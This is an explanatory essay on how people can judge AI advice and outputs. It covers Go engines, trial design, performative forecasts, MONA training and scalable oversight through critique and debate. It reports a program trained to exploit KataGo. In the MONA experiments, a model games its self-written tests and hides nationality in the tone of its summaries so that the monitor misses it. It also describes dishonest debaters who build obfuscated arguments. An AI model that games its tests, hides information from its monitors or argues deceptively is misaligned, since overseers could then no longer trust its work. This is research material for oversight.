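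These figures are calculated for hypothetical players, and nobody was tested on the lines. They also exaggerate the danger somewhat. A player who chooses a second-best move that is only 10 centipawns worse loses the equivalent of a tenth of a pawn, which probably won't lose her the game. If her opponent misses his best reply, that usually helps her. So the table shows how likely she is to follow the engine's line, but she may still do well after leaving it. Even so, Barthelemy seems right to recommend that engines show how hard a line is to play as well as how good it is.

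Grandmasters have learned to exploit the difference between the two values when they play each other. Jacobs reports that some young players choose lines that the engine rates slightly lower because their opponents will find them unfamiliar and hard to handle. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long marked as flawed. His opponent had to think for himself instead of relying on preparation, and Praggnanandhaa won the game.

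The same problem exists outside games. The hospital pharmacist's recipe might give an excellent yield if the producer directed every step, but fail if she has to judge by eye whether a mixture has cooled enough. She could ask the producer which steps leave no room for error, and whether there is a lower-yield recipe that she is less likely to ruin.

### Starting with a 99 per cent chance

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows how much the two values can differ. According to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, he placed two extra stones on the board before play began, which put him about 18.5 points ahead. He had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four graphics cards.

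The engine evaluation in the broadcast gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start. He had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). These estimates don't really conflict, because the first is roughly his chance if an engine plays both sides, whereas he had to play his side himself. He had good reason to be pessimistic, since he had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice, even with two extra stones. A Go teacher in Lantz's *go lives* estimates that another engine, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals who get the same handicap.

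He lost the first game after an unfamiliar early move upset his plans and he later miscalculated. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If his chance in each game had been 10 per cent, he would have won at least two of the three only about 3 per cent of the time. Months of preparation and five hours of thinking time had probably raised his chance well above that, though three games are too few to tell how far. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

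He had learned a great deal from the engine, but he won partly by choosing moves it would have rated below its top choice. In the second game, he used the long corner pattern to settle a large area early, which left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game. In the third, he knowingly accepted small losses in one corner to avoid a difficult fight. The broadcast evaluation would have fallen slightly each time he did this, but his own chance of winning presumably rose because he had fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

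He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A strong human in that position would try moves that are bad against perfect replies but hard for a tired opponent to answer. An engine that scores each move by how the game would go against another engine won't rate those moves highly.

### Losing to moves that a middling player could answer

So far, I have assumed that the engine is right about how the game would go if it played on. It usually is, but an engine that is far better than any human on average can still make a terrible move in a particular position.

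*Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go engine that beats the best human players. The program succeeded by leading KataGo to end games too early, as though KataGo had already won, rather than by playing better Go. Even an ordinary club player could counter its moves and beat it.

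An engine's measured strength is an average over the positions in which people have tested it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and those games were unlikely to reach positions that only a very strange opponent would create. The attacking program looked for such positions. Developers can train the engine on the games it lost, but that only addresses tricks that somebody has already found.

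A player who can consult an engine at every move benefits from overruling moves that look wrong to her only if she is good enough at spotting blunders. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is a blunder that lowers her chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and that her own move would be 2 points worse than the best one on average. If she overrules a blunder, she gains 48 points, and if she overrules a good move, she loses 2. Overruling therefore helps only if more than one in 25 of the moves she overrules are blunders, which is 40 times the rate among all the engine's recommendations.

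Strangeness alone is a poor reason to overrule the engine, because move 37 looked strange to almost everyone. She would do better to rely on something simple that she knows for certain. For example, if the engine recommends ending the game and she can see that a large area is still undecided, she should probably keep playing. She can notice this without having to judge the whole position, which the engine does much better than she does.

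### Why games are an easy case

All this makes acting on unexplained advice look safer than it will be elsewhere. Dean points out that Go has fixed, deterministic rules and a single result. Everybody agrees on what counts as winning, so there is no specification gap, and the game stays the same after an engine has learned it. The grid company, however, adds power stations and customers every year, and it has several goals at once that nobody has fully written down.

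Results also come quickly. A professional who adopts a bad opening from an engine will probably find out within a season, and an engine can play millions of practice games before anyone relies on it. By contrast, a retailer who follows a pricing plan might wait a year and still not know whether her sales were due to the plan or the weather.

Finally, nobody gets hurt when a player loses. When Shin Jin-seo lost his first game to KataGo, he missed a bonus of 50 million won, about $36,000. He could study what had gone wrong, and two days later he tried something else in a new game with the same two-stone handicap.

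## Judging strategies whose results come late

A Go player who loses with an engine's opening can try another one two days later, but a ministry that follows an AI system's housing plan cannot go back and try a different one. Suppose the plan lets builders put up taller blocks near railway stations in 40 towns. The system predicts that after six years, rents there will be 4 per cent lower than they would have been without the plan.

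This advice is hard to judge partly because its results come late. By the sixth year, banks will have lent money against the new flats, councils will have planned schools around them, and the ministry may have extended the plan to other towns. A retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it sets prices every quarter and needs 18 months to learn whether a price cut won loyal customers, it will make six more pricing decisions before it knows whether the first was a mistake.

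The ministry can check an earlier measure, such as how many building permits the towns issue in the first year. If they issue none, the plan is failing. But permits don't measure rents, and a good early sign can mislead, as it did with the heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but killed patients. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users of an online shop, but they measured only the short-term effect on sales. A purchase prompted by a misleading description counts as a sale this month, though the shopper may never come back.

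The other obstacle is that nobody will ever see what rents would have been without the plan, and waiting longer doesn't help with that.

### The result nobody sees

What would have happened under the choice that nobody made is the *counterfactual*. Let *Y*₁ be a shop's sales if it follows the pricing plan and *Y*₀ its sales over the same period if it doesn't. The plan's effect on that shop is

*Y*₁ − *Y*₀

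The company can observe a shop's sales with the plan or without it, but not both. It usually estimates the missing number from last year's sales. If a shop sold 100 coats last winter and 106 this winter with the plan, the plan seems to have raised sales by six. But if this winter was cold and the shop would have sold 108 anyway, the plan reduced sales by two.

With many shops, the retailer can estimate a plan's average effect without knowing its effect on any one shop. It chooses half the shops at random to follow the plan. Because the choice is random, the average sales of the other half are a fair estimate of what the first half would have sold without the plan. The retailer's AI system recommended cutting prices in the northern cities and keeping them the same everywhere else. That makes the comparison hard, because the north also has different weather and different competitors. The retailer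 would learn much more by cutting prices in a random half of the northern shops.

Even when a company chooses at random which shops lower their prices, customers who switch between shops can distort the comparison. Suppose a shop with lower prices sells ten more coats, but six of the buyers would otherwise have gone to a full-price branch down the road. The two shops' sales now differ by 16 coats, although the company sold only four more. The company can avoid most of this distortion by setting the same prices in every shop in a city and choosing at random which cities get the lower prices, but then it has 40 cities to compare instead of 400 shops.

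### Setting up the comparison beforehand

The operator has to arrange most of this before the plan starts. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the predicted result, the date by which it should appear, and what would count as failure. Researchers often do this in a public registry, as Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, did for an experiment that varied how much new founders learned about using AI. Without a written prediction, a ministry whose rents didn't fall can point to the new jobs instead.
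2. If there are many shops, firms or towns, choose at random which ones follow the plan.
3. If everybody has to get the plan eventually, phase it in, and let chance decide who goes first. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, another registered trial, offers a course to half of its participants and gives the rest access after a survey six months later. The comparison lasts only until then, so this works badly for harms that take two years to appear.
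4. If the operator can't choose at random, build a comparison from similar places. Suppose a mixture of 60 per cent of one town's rents and 40 per cent of another's has tracked the rents in a third town for ten years. If the third town adopts the plan and its rents then fall below the mixture, the plan may be the reason. So may a factory that closed there the same year.
5. If none of this is possible, say beforehand that the result won't settle whether the plan was good.

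When a plan is phased in across regions, the first region may have followed it for three years by the time the last one starts, and the plan's effect there may have grown or faded as people got used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore examines which designs trials of AI-assisted decisions used and whether they measured how the effect changes with repeated use. An average over all the regions could hide that a plan helps for a year and then does harm.

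Governments are often left with the fifth step. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes the tariffs that the US government presented in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. This doesn't prove that officials asked a chatbot, but if they did, they could learn little from the trade figures about whether the advice was good, because they couldn't see what would have happened under the old tariffs.

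### How many shops it takes

Even a well-designed comparison may be too small to detect the effect. Suppose sales vary between shops with a standard deviation of σ, and the company puts *n* shops in each group. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), which is roughly how far chance alone moves it.

By the usual standard, the company counts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ². Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round this up to

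*n* = 16σ² / δ²

If we measure the effect in standard deviations, *n* is 16 divided by the square of the effect. An effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 shops in each group, or 3,200 altogether, and an effect half as large needs four times as many. A retailer with 200 shops can reliably detect only effects of 0.4 or more.

The retailer can use fewer shops if it adjusts for earlier sales. If last year's sales explain three quarters of the variation between shops, only a quarter remains as noise, and 400 shops per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.1.

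The ministry has 40 towns. If rent growth over six years varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the predicted 4-point effect is 0.8 standard deviations. If the ministry applies the plan in 20 towns and not in the other 20, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of detecting that effect. If it applies the plan to the whole country at once, it would have no towns left for comparison and couldn't detect the effect this way.

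Small trials also mislead people when they seem to succeed. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages, in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old page and 12 of 75 visitors to the new one did what the company wanted. The reported improvement was 337 per cent. The test would have needed 41,642 visitors per page to detect an improvement of even 10 per cent, which is large for a single change. A 337 per cent improvement can be detected with far fewer visitors, but Kohavi and colleagues had never seen one anywhere near that size in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft, so luck is the better explanation. In a small trial, only a lucky result looks big enough to be real, so the successes people hear about will usually be exaggerated.

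### Promising ideas that mostly fail

It matters how many plans would work in the first place. Large websites run thousands of these experiments, and they test ideas that their own staff expected to help. Dmitriev (2016) reports that at Microsoft about a third of ideas had a clear positive effect, a third made no clear difference, and a third did clear harm. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates from several companies, and calculated how many of the apparent successes would be false:

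| Where the ideas came from | Ideas that helped | False successes if tests detect 80% of real effects | False successes if tests detect 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

As with laboratory assays, the smaller the share of ideas that work, the larger the share of apparent successes that are false. A test that is too small makes this worse, because it misses most of the good ideas but still lets through as many bad ones as a larger test would.

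The companies may count successes differently, and it is harder to improve a website that others have already spent years improving. An AI system's pricing plan might have better odds than an employee's idea, but sounding sensible isn't enough reason to assume so, since all of these ideas sounded sensible to somebody. If a company follows ten plans a year and can't measure any of them, most may have no effect and some may lose it money.

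### Why old records can't judge a new plan

A company that doesn't want to wait for a trial may hope to learn from its records. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new way of deciding would have done, using data from an old one. The usual method weights each record by how much more often the new plan would have made the choice in it:

weight = (chance that the new plan makes this choice here) / (chance that the old one did)

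Suppose managers used to discount coats by 5 per cent in a randomly chosen tenth of weeks, and the new plan applies that discount every week. Each discounted week gets a weight of 10, and every other week gets a weight of zero. The average of the weighted sales across all weeks then estimates average weekly sales under the plan, but only 100 of every 1,000 recorded weeks inform the estimate.

Suppose the plan cuts prices by 30 per cent, which no manager ever did. The old chance is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no records to apply it to. The method needs what statisticians call *overlap*, which means that managers must sometimes have done whatever the new plan might do in the same situation. Records of 30 per cent cuts in closing-down sales wouldn't count, because a shop that is closing attracts different customers.

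This problem is much worse for strategies, because they consist of many choices in a row. If a plan has 12 monthly steps, and managers happened to choose each one a tenth of the time, they would have followed the whole plan once in a trillion tries. The company could have records of managers taking each step but no record of them following the whole plan.

It can still fit a curve to its sales at the prices it has tried and extend the curve. If a 5 per cent cut sold 8 per cent more coats, perhaps a 30 per cent cut would sell 48 per cent more. But this assumes that sales keep rising in proportion to the cut, and competitors who ignored a small cut may match a large one. So records are most useful for plans close to what the company already does, which are the plans it least needs an AI system for.

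### Trials of AI advice

Some researchers have instead randomised who gets AI advice and waited for the results. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in Kenya, which ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls and car washes. The researchers set up GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now old, to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and half of the owners could ask it for advice over WhatsApp. The other half got an online training guide.

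On average, the advice made almost no difference to sales and profits. But among owners in the better-performing half before the trial, those with the AI adviser earned about 15 per cent more than those without it. In the weaker half, owners with the adviser earned nearly 10 per cent less than those without it.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. It mixed generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, with ideas for the particular business. Weaker owners tended to act on the generic suggestions, which cut their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories.

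If this is right, the same AI helped or harmed people depending on how well they filtered its advice. But the evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. By the rule of 16, groups of 320 can reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, and groups of 160 only about 0.32. Adjusting for earlier results would let researchers detect smaller effects. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the trial's journal article, puts the gap between stronger and weaker owners at just over 0.20 and says only that the stronger ones "may have benefited". The explanation for the split is even less certain. The trial randomly assigned access to advice, but the owners chose which advice to follow, and a price cut might hurt a struggling shop more than a thriving one regardless of the owner's judgement.

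A newer experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), found larger gains, but it didn't test AI advice. The researchers gave some of 515 startups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, were 18 per cent more likely to get paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The gains were largest at or above the 90th percentile, so the average may depend heavily on about 50 firms. The result resembles the Kenyan one, but the Kenyan owners were strong before the trial, while these firms were identified as top performers afterwards, so a founder can't tell from it whether she will be one of them.

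Other researchers have measured forecasts instead of profits. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers to forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that each manager first privately forecast the price one month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate.

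A sample of three hundred managers is large enough to show that ChatGPT made people more optimistic. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT made them worse at forecasting, because every forecast was about the same company, Nvidia. If Nvidia's price had risen faster, the optimists would have done better with the same reasoning.

Governments have run fewer trials. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested generative AI with officials who decide benefit claims. They report that it may make officials' decisions more alike. That is useful if the officials were mostly right, but it would also happen if they all copied the same mistake. Magesh and colleagues conclude that researchers need to evaluate such systems rigorously where people will use them.

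More results should come from trials that researchers have registered or begun. Innovations for Poverty Action describes a pilot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania, some of whom get a voice chatbot for business guidance, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes a similar plan for unregistered firms. de Silva (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, registered a trial, due to end in January 2028, that will measure whether an AI system leads Sri Lankan officials to use more research evidence. Finding out whether their policies then work better would take longer, and their ministry may have too few policies to compare.

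### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Suppose an AI system predicts that a shop will sell 40 coats this month, so the manager orders 40. 100 customers want one, but the shop can sell only the 40 it has, so the forecast comes true. Any forecast from zero to 100 would have come true, because the manager would have ordered that many coats. When the company trains the system on this month's sales, the system predicts 40 again.

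Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account of predictions like this, which they called *performative*: the predictions inform decisions that change the outcomes being predicted. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their work, a prediction rule is *performatively stable* if it fits the outcomes that result from acting on it. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when people act on rule θ. A rule θ* is stable if it has the lowest average error on *D*(θ*), so retraining it on new data doesn't change it. The forecast of 40 coats is stable even though the shop is still turning away 60 customers.

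A good record of predictions therefore doesn't show that following them did any good. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it helps to shape and still have the highest possible average loss on those outcomes.

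A plan can come true because people act on it. If a ministry announces that an AI system has picked a town as the next place to grow, builders will buy land there and employers may follow. The town grows, and the plan looks like good foresight, although any other town might have grown as much after the same announcement. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* reports that sociologists found a similar effect in finance, where the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, partly "made itself true" because traders used it.

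This isn't always bad. If the ministry mainly wants builders to agree on one town, so that it can run a single new railway line there, a forecast that gets them to agree serves that purpose. But it would be a mistake to treat the forecast's success as evidence that the producer knows where towns will grow, and then to trust the producer about where to build a hospital.

An operator can find out how much a forecast affects the outcome it predicts by sometimes not acting on it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats putting a prediction into use as an intervention, so measuring its effect requires a comparison. The company could pick a few shops at random each month and send them 50 per cent more coats than the forecast. If those shops sell the extra coats too, the forecast has been holding sales down. The ministry can't easily do this with towns, but it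 can keep some of the system's forecasts sealed until the results are in, so that nobody acts on them.

### Rewarding results or reasons

An operator who asks for advice repeatedly also has to decide which advice to encourage. She can reward advice that turned out well, or advice she found convincing before anyone knew the result. AI developers face the same choice when they train a producer.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, use the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on the profits that followed its decisions about products and hiring. Or they could train it to recommend what looks good, before the results are known, to a human supervisor who uses AI tools to study each proposal. As a compromise, the supervisor could approve several proposals and let a system trained on long-term results choose among them.

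Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer judging a strategy's reasoning to judging its results. They argue that collecting results for policy and forecasts decades ahead is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". They also expect capable systems to find ways to make results look good when they aren't. They admit that on any single measure, a system trained on results can almost always do better, and that systems trained this way overtook carefully structured ones in image recognition and language.

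In mathematics, judging each step has worked well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained on feedback for each step to grade solutions was much more reliable, but noted that nobody knows how far this applies to other fields. Unlike a step in a proof, which is right or wrong when it is written, a step in a housing plan, such as "builders will respond to the new rules", is itself a forecast.

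*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, so it reinforces early steps that make later rewards easy to get. Under MONA, the system maximises only the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

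The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA on tasks that have a loophole. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were far too easy, so its programs scored well on those tests but did badly on tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

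In another task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions scored slightly worse.

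The trick came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. So calling something approval isn't enough if it depends on results. A manager who approves the plans of whichever adviser did best last quarter is rewarding results, even if she reads every plan first.

Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would probably never find AlphaGo's move 37, because no overseer would have seen its value beforehand. In 2025 they didn't recommend the method for existing systems, since they thought the harm from strange plans was still limited. MONA also doesn't stop a system from winning approval with a single plan that merely sounds good, which is a serious weakness because AI systems are so persuasive.

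Which loss is worse depends on how well the measure tracks what the operator wants. In Go the measure tracks it perfectly, so rewarding results loses nothing. Suppose a retailer considers plans that nobody there can understand, each of which should raise this year's profit by £1 million. Some do so harmlessly, while others do so in ways that drive away customers, which costs a further £5 million over the next few years. Using the plans pays only if fewer than one in five are harmful, and the retailer can't work out that proportion from this year's profit.

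The retailer can reasonably use the arrangement in between. Her managers approve only price changes whose reasons they can follow and check, and she then picks among those by testing them in randomly chosen shops. She should keep some of the shops in the trial for another two years and count returning customers as well as profit. She will miss some good plans that her managers couldn't understand, but she can test one in a few shops if a bad result there wouldn't hurt her much.

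The ministry has to judge the plan mostly by the reasons for it, because results come too late and there are too few of them. Officials should write down why they approve the plan before it starts, and should later be judged by that record as well as by the rents. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck decided the outcome. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults that included it. AI advice sometimes reduced such biases, depending on the bias and on how the researchers had designed the advice. A written record is a simpler protection. If rents fall because a recession has emptied the new flats, the officials can see from the record that the fall had nothing to do with their reasons for expecting lower rents.

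## Using other AI systems to check the output

Officials may not be able to tell whether the reasons given for a housing plan are good, and an engineer can't read all of a million lines of code. Both can ask another AI system for help. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. The main ones are critique, debate and decomposition. In each, the person judges something smaller than the whole output, such as a single alleged fault.

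### Asking for a list of flaws

In critique, the grid company gives the code and its specification to a second model, which lists possible faults. For each fault, the model must point to the lines involved and supply an input that makes the program go wrong. The engineer then runs that input and reads those lines. Leike gave much the same example in his 2023 talk, and said that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it.

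AI critics invent problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but their reports can still be useful. Suppose a model lists 200 possible faults in a program and an engineer needs 20 minutes to check each one. She finishes in about 67 hours, while reading the whole program would take 3,000. If only ten of the faults are real, she spends most of that time on false alarms but still finds ten faults she would probably have missed.

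Leike also proposed using planted flaws to measure whether a critic helps. Researchers show some reviewers the original answer and others a flawed copy, with or without the critic's help, and count how many find the flaw. People found more flaws in summaries when his team gave them AI-written critiques, though he described the effect as fairly subtle. A member of his audience pointed out that a critic might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw itself, which would make it look more useful than it is.

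### Letting two models argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works like this:

1. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question.
2. They take turns to argue for their own answer and attack the other's.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model is right. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

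*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a code library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. The person judging the debate now only has to look up which version is installed.

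The theoretical case for debate extends the comparison with P and NP. A judge who can only do quick calculations can answer questions in P on her own, and questions in NP if someone gives her the right evidence. *AI safety via debate* proves that a debate of many turns lets her answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

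A board game shows why this is possible. Suppose you want to know whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 20 turns, with ten possible moves each turn. There are 10²⁰ possible games, far too many to check. But if two perfect players play each other, you only have to watch one game and see who wins, because each player picks the moves that are worst for the other.

Real models aren't perfect players, and people sometimes misjudge even a simple step. The 2018 debate proposal also assumed that the honest debater could do an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even if the dishonest one has far more. However, the debaters have to write out the full argument, which for a program would mean documenting how and why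 every piece of code works.

### Splitting the question

Decomposition breaks a question into parts until a person can check each part in a reasonable time, and then combines the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one form, "factored cognition", which the research organisation Ought studied. In a related method, iterated amplification, developers combine answers to easy subquestions and use the result to train a model on the hard question.

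The grid company might ask whether the program always keeps enough spare power. It could split this into three smaller questions: whether the program reads the demand forecast correctly, whether it identifies the largest station that could fail, and whether it can start a replacement in time. The company could keep splitting these questions until somebody has to check only ten lines.

Small error rates add up, however. If the answer depends on 200 parts and the checkers judge each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, they will judge all 200 correctly only 13 per cent of the time. The whole can also fail even when every part is correct. If two files 400,000 lines apart affect each other, somebody has to think to ask about the interaction before anyone can check it.

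A debate can save much of the work of checking an output, because the opponent chooses which part to examine and nobody has to check the rest. But the opponent has to know where the fault is.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater has to pick one to challenge, and has about a one in ten chance of picking correctly. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten smaller ones. After a few rounds, the honest debater has almost certainly failed to find the error,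 and the judge sees an argument that survived every challenge.

The judge could run the quick test herself here, but most questions have no such test. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in debate experiments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it as long, complicated chains of argument to which the honest side has no short reply. A business plan with 80 plausible steps could easily pose the same problem.

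Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is to let the honest side say "something here is wrong, but I don't know what". In their prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.
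5. The prover earns more the further off the estimator's probabilities are, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator assigns a probability of 100 per cent to there being a false claim among the ten, and 10 per cent to each claim being the false one. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it can't find a probability that is badly wrong, and it receives very little reward.

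The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies show this, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error overturns it, so ρ is 10. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the claim with ten subclaims.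 Unfortunately, "no cable ever overloads" is the second kind of claim, because every part of the program has to work correctly.

The prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but the operator loses a good output. Each claim must also be split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows as 2^(3*q*) with the number of subclaims *q*. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. These are mathematical results about idealised players, and an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the six authors later found and fixed.

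### Testing debate on people and models

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a story that a weaker judge couldn't see, and the debates helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year and found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting a text that the judge lacked. An operator, by contrast, usually has the output but can't understand it.

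Both groups also compared debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues think this setup makes consultancy look worse than it is, because it forces the model to argue for answers it wouldn't have given.

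They therefore let one model write its own solution and argue for it, and compared the judge's verdicts with and without a critic that could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions:

| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
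|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. These critics were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked their claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a tired engineer could easily make the same mistake and write "the AI reviewer raised concerns about line 40" without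 looking at line 40.

Letting the two sides answer each other added nothing measurable. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so an operator who wants help with code can probably ask for a critique and skip the rest of the debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on AI debate with 507 people, who had to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of them started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that may be due to chance.

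The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. Tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent, so about half of the gain could have come from people merely doubting their first answer. A score of 57.6 per cent is also far too low for deciding whether to run a power grid.

Across these debates and a related experiment, judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgements. These confident judgements made up 28 per cent of the total. An operator could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for another kind of check. But the programmers who missed silent faults were mostly confident too, so she should measure how well confidence predicts accuracy among her own reviewers before relying on it.

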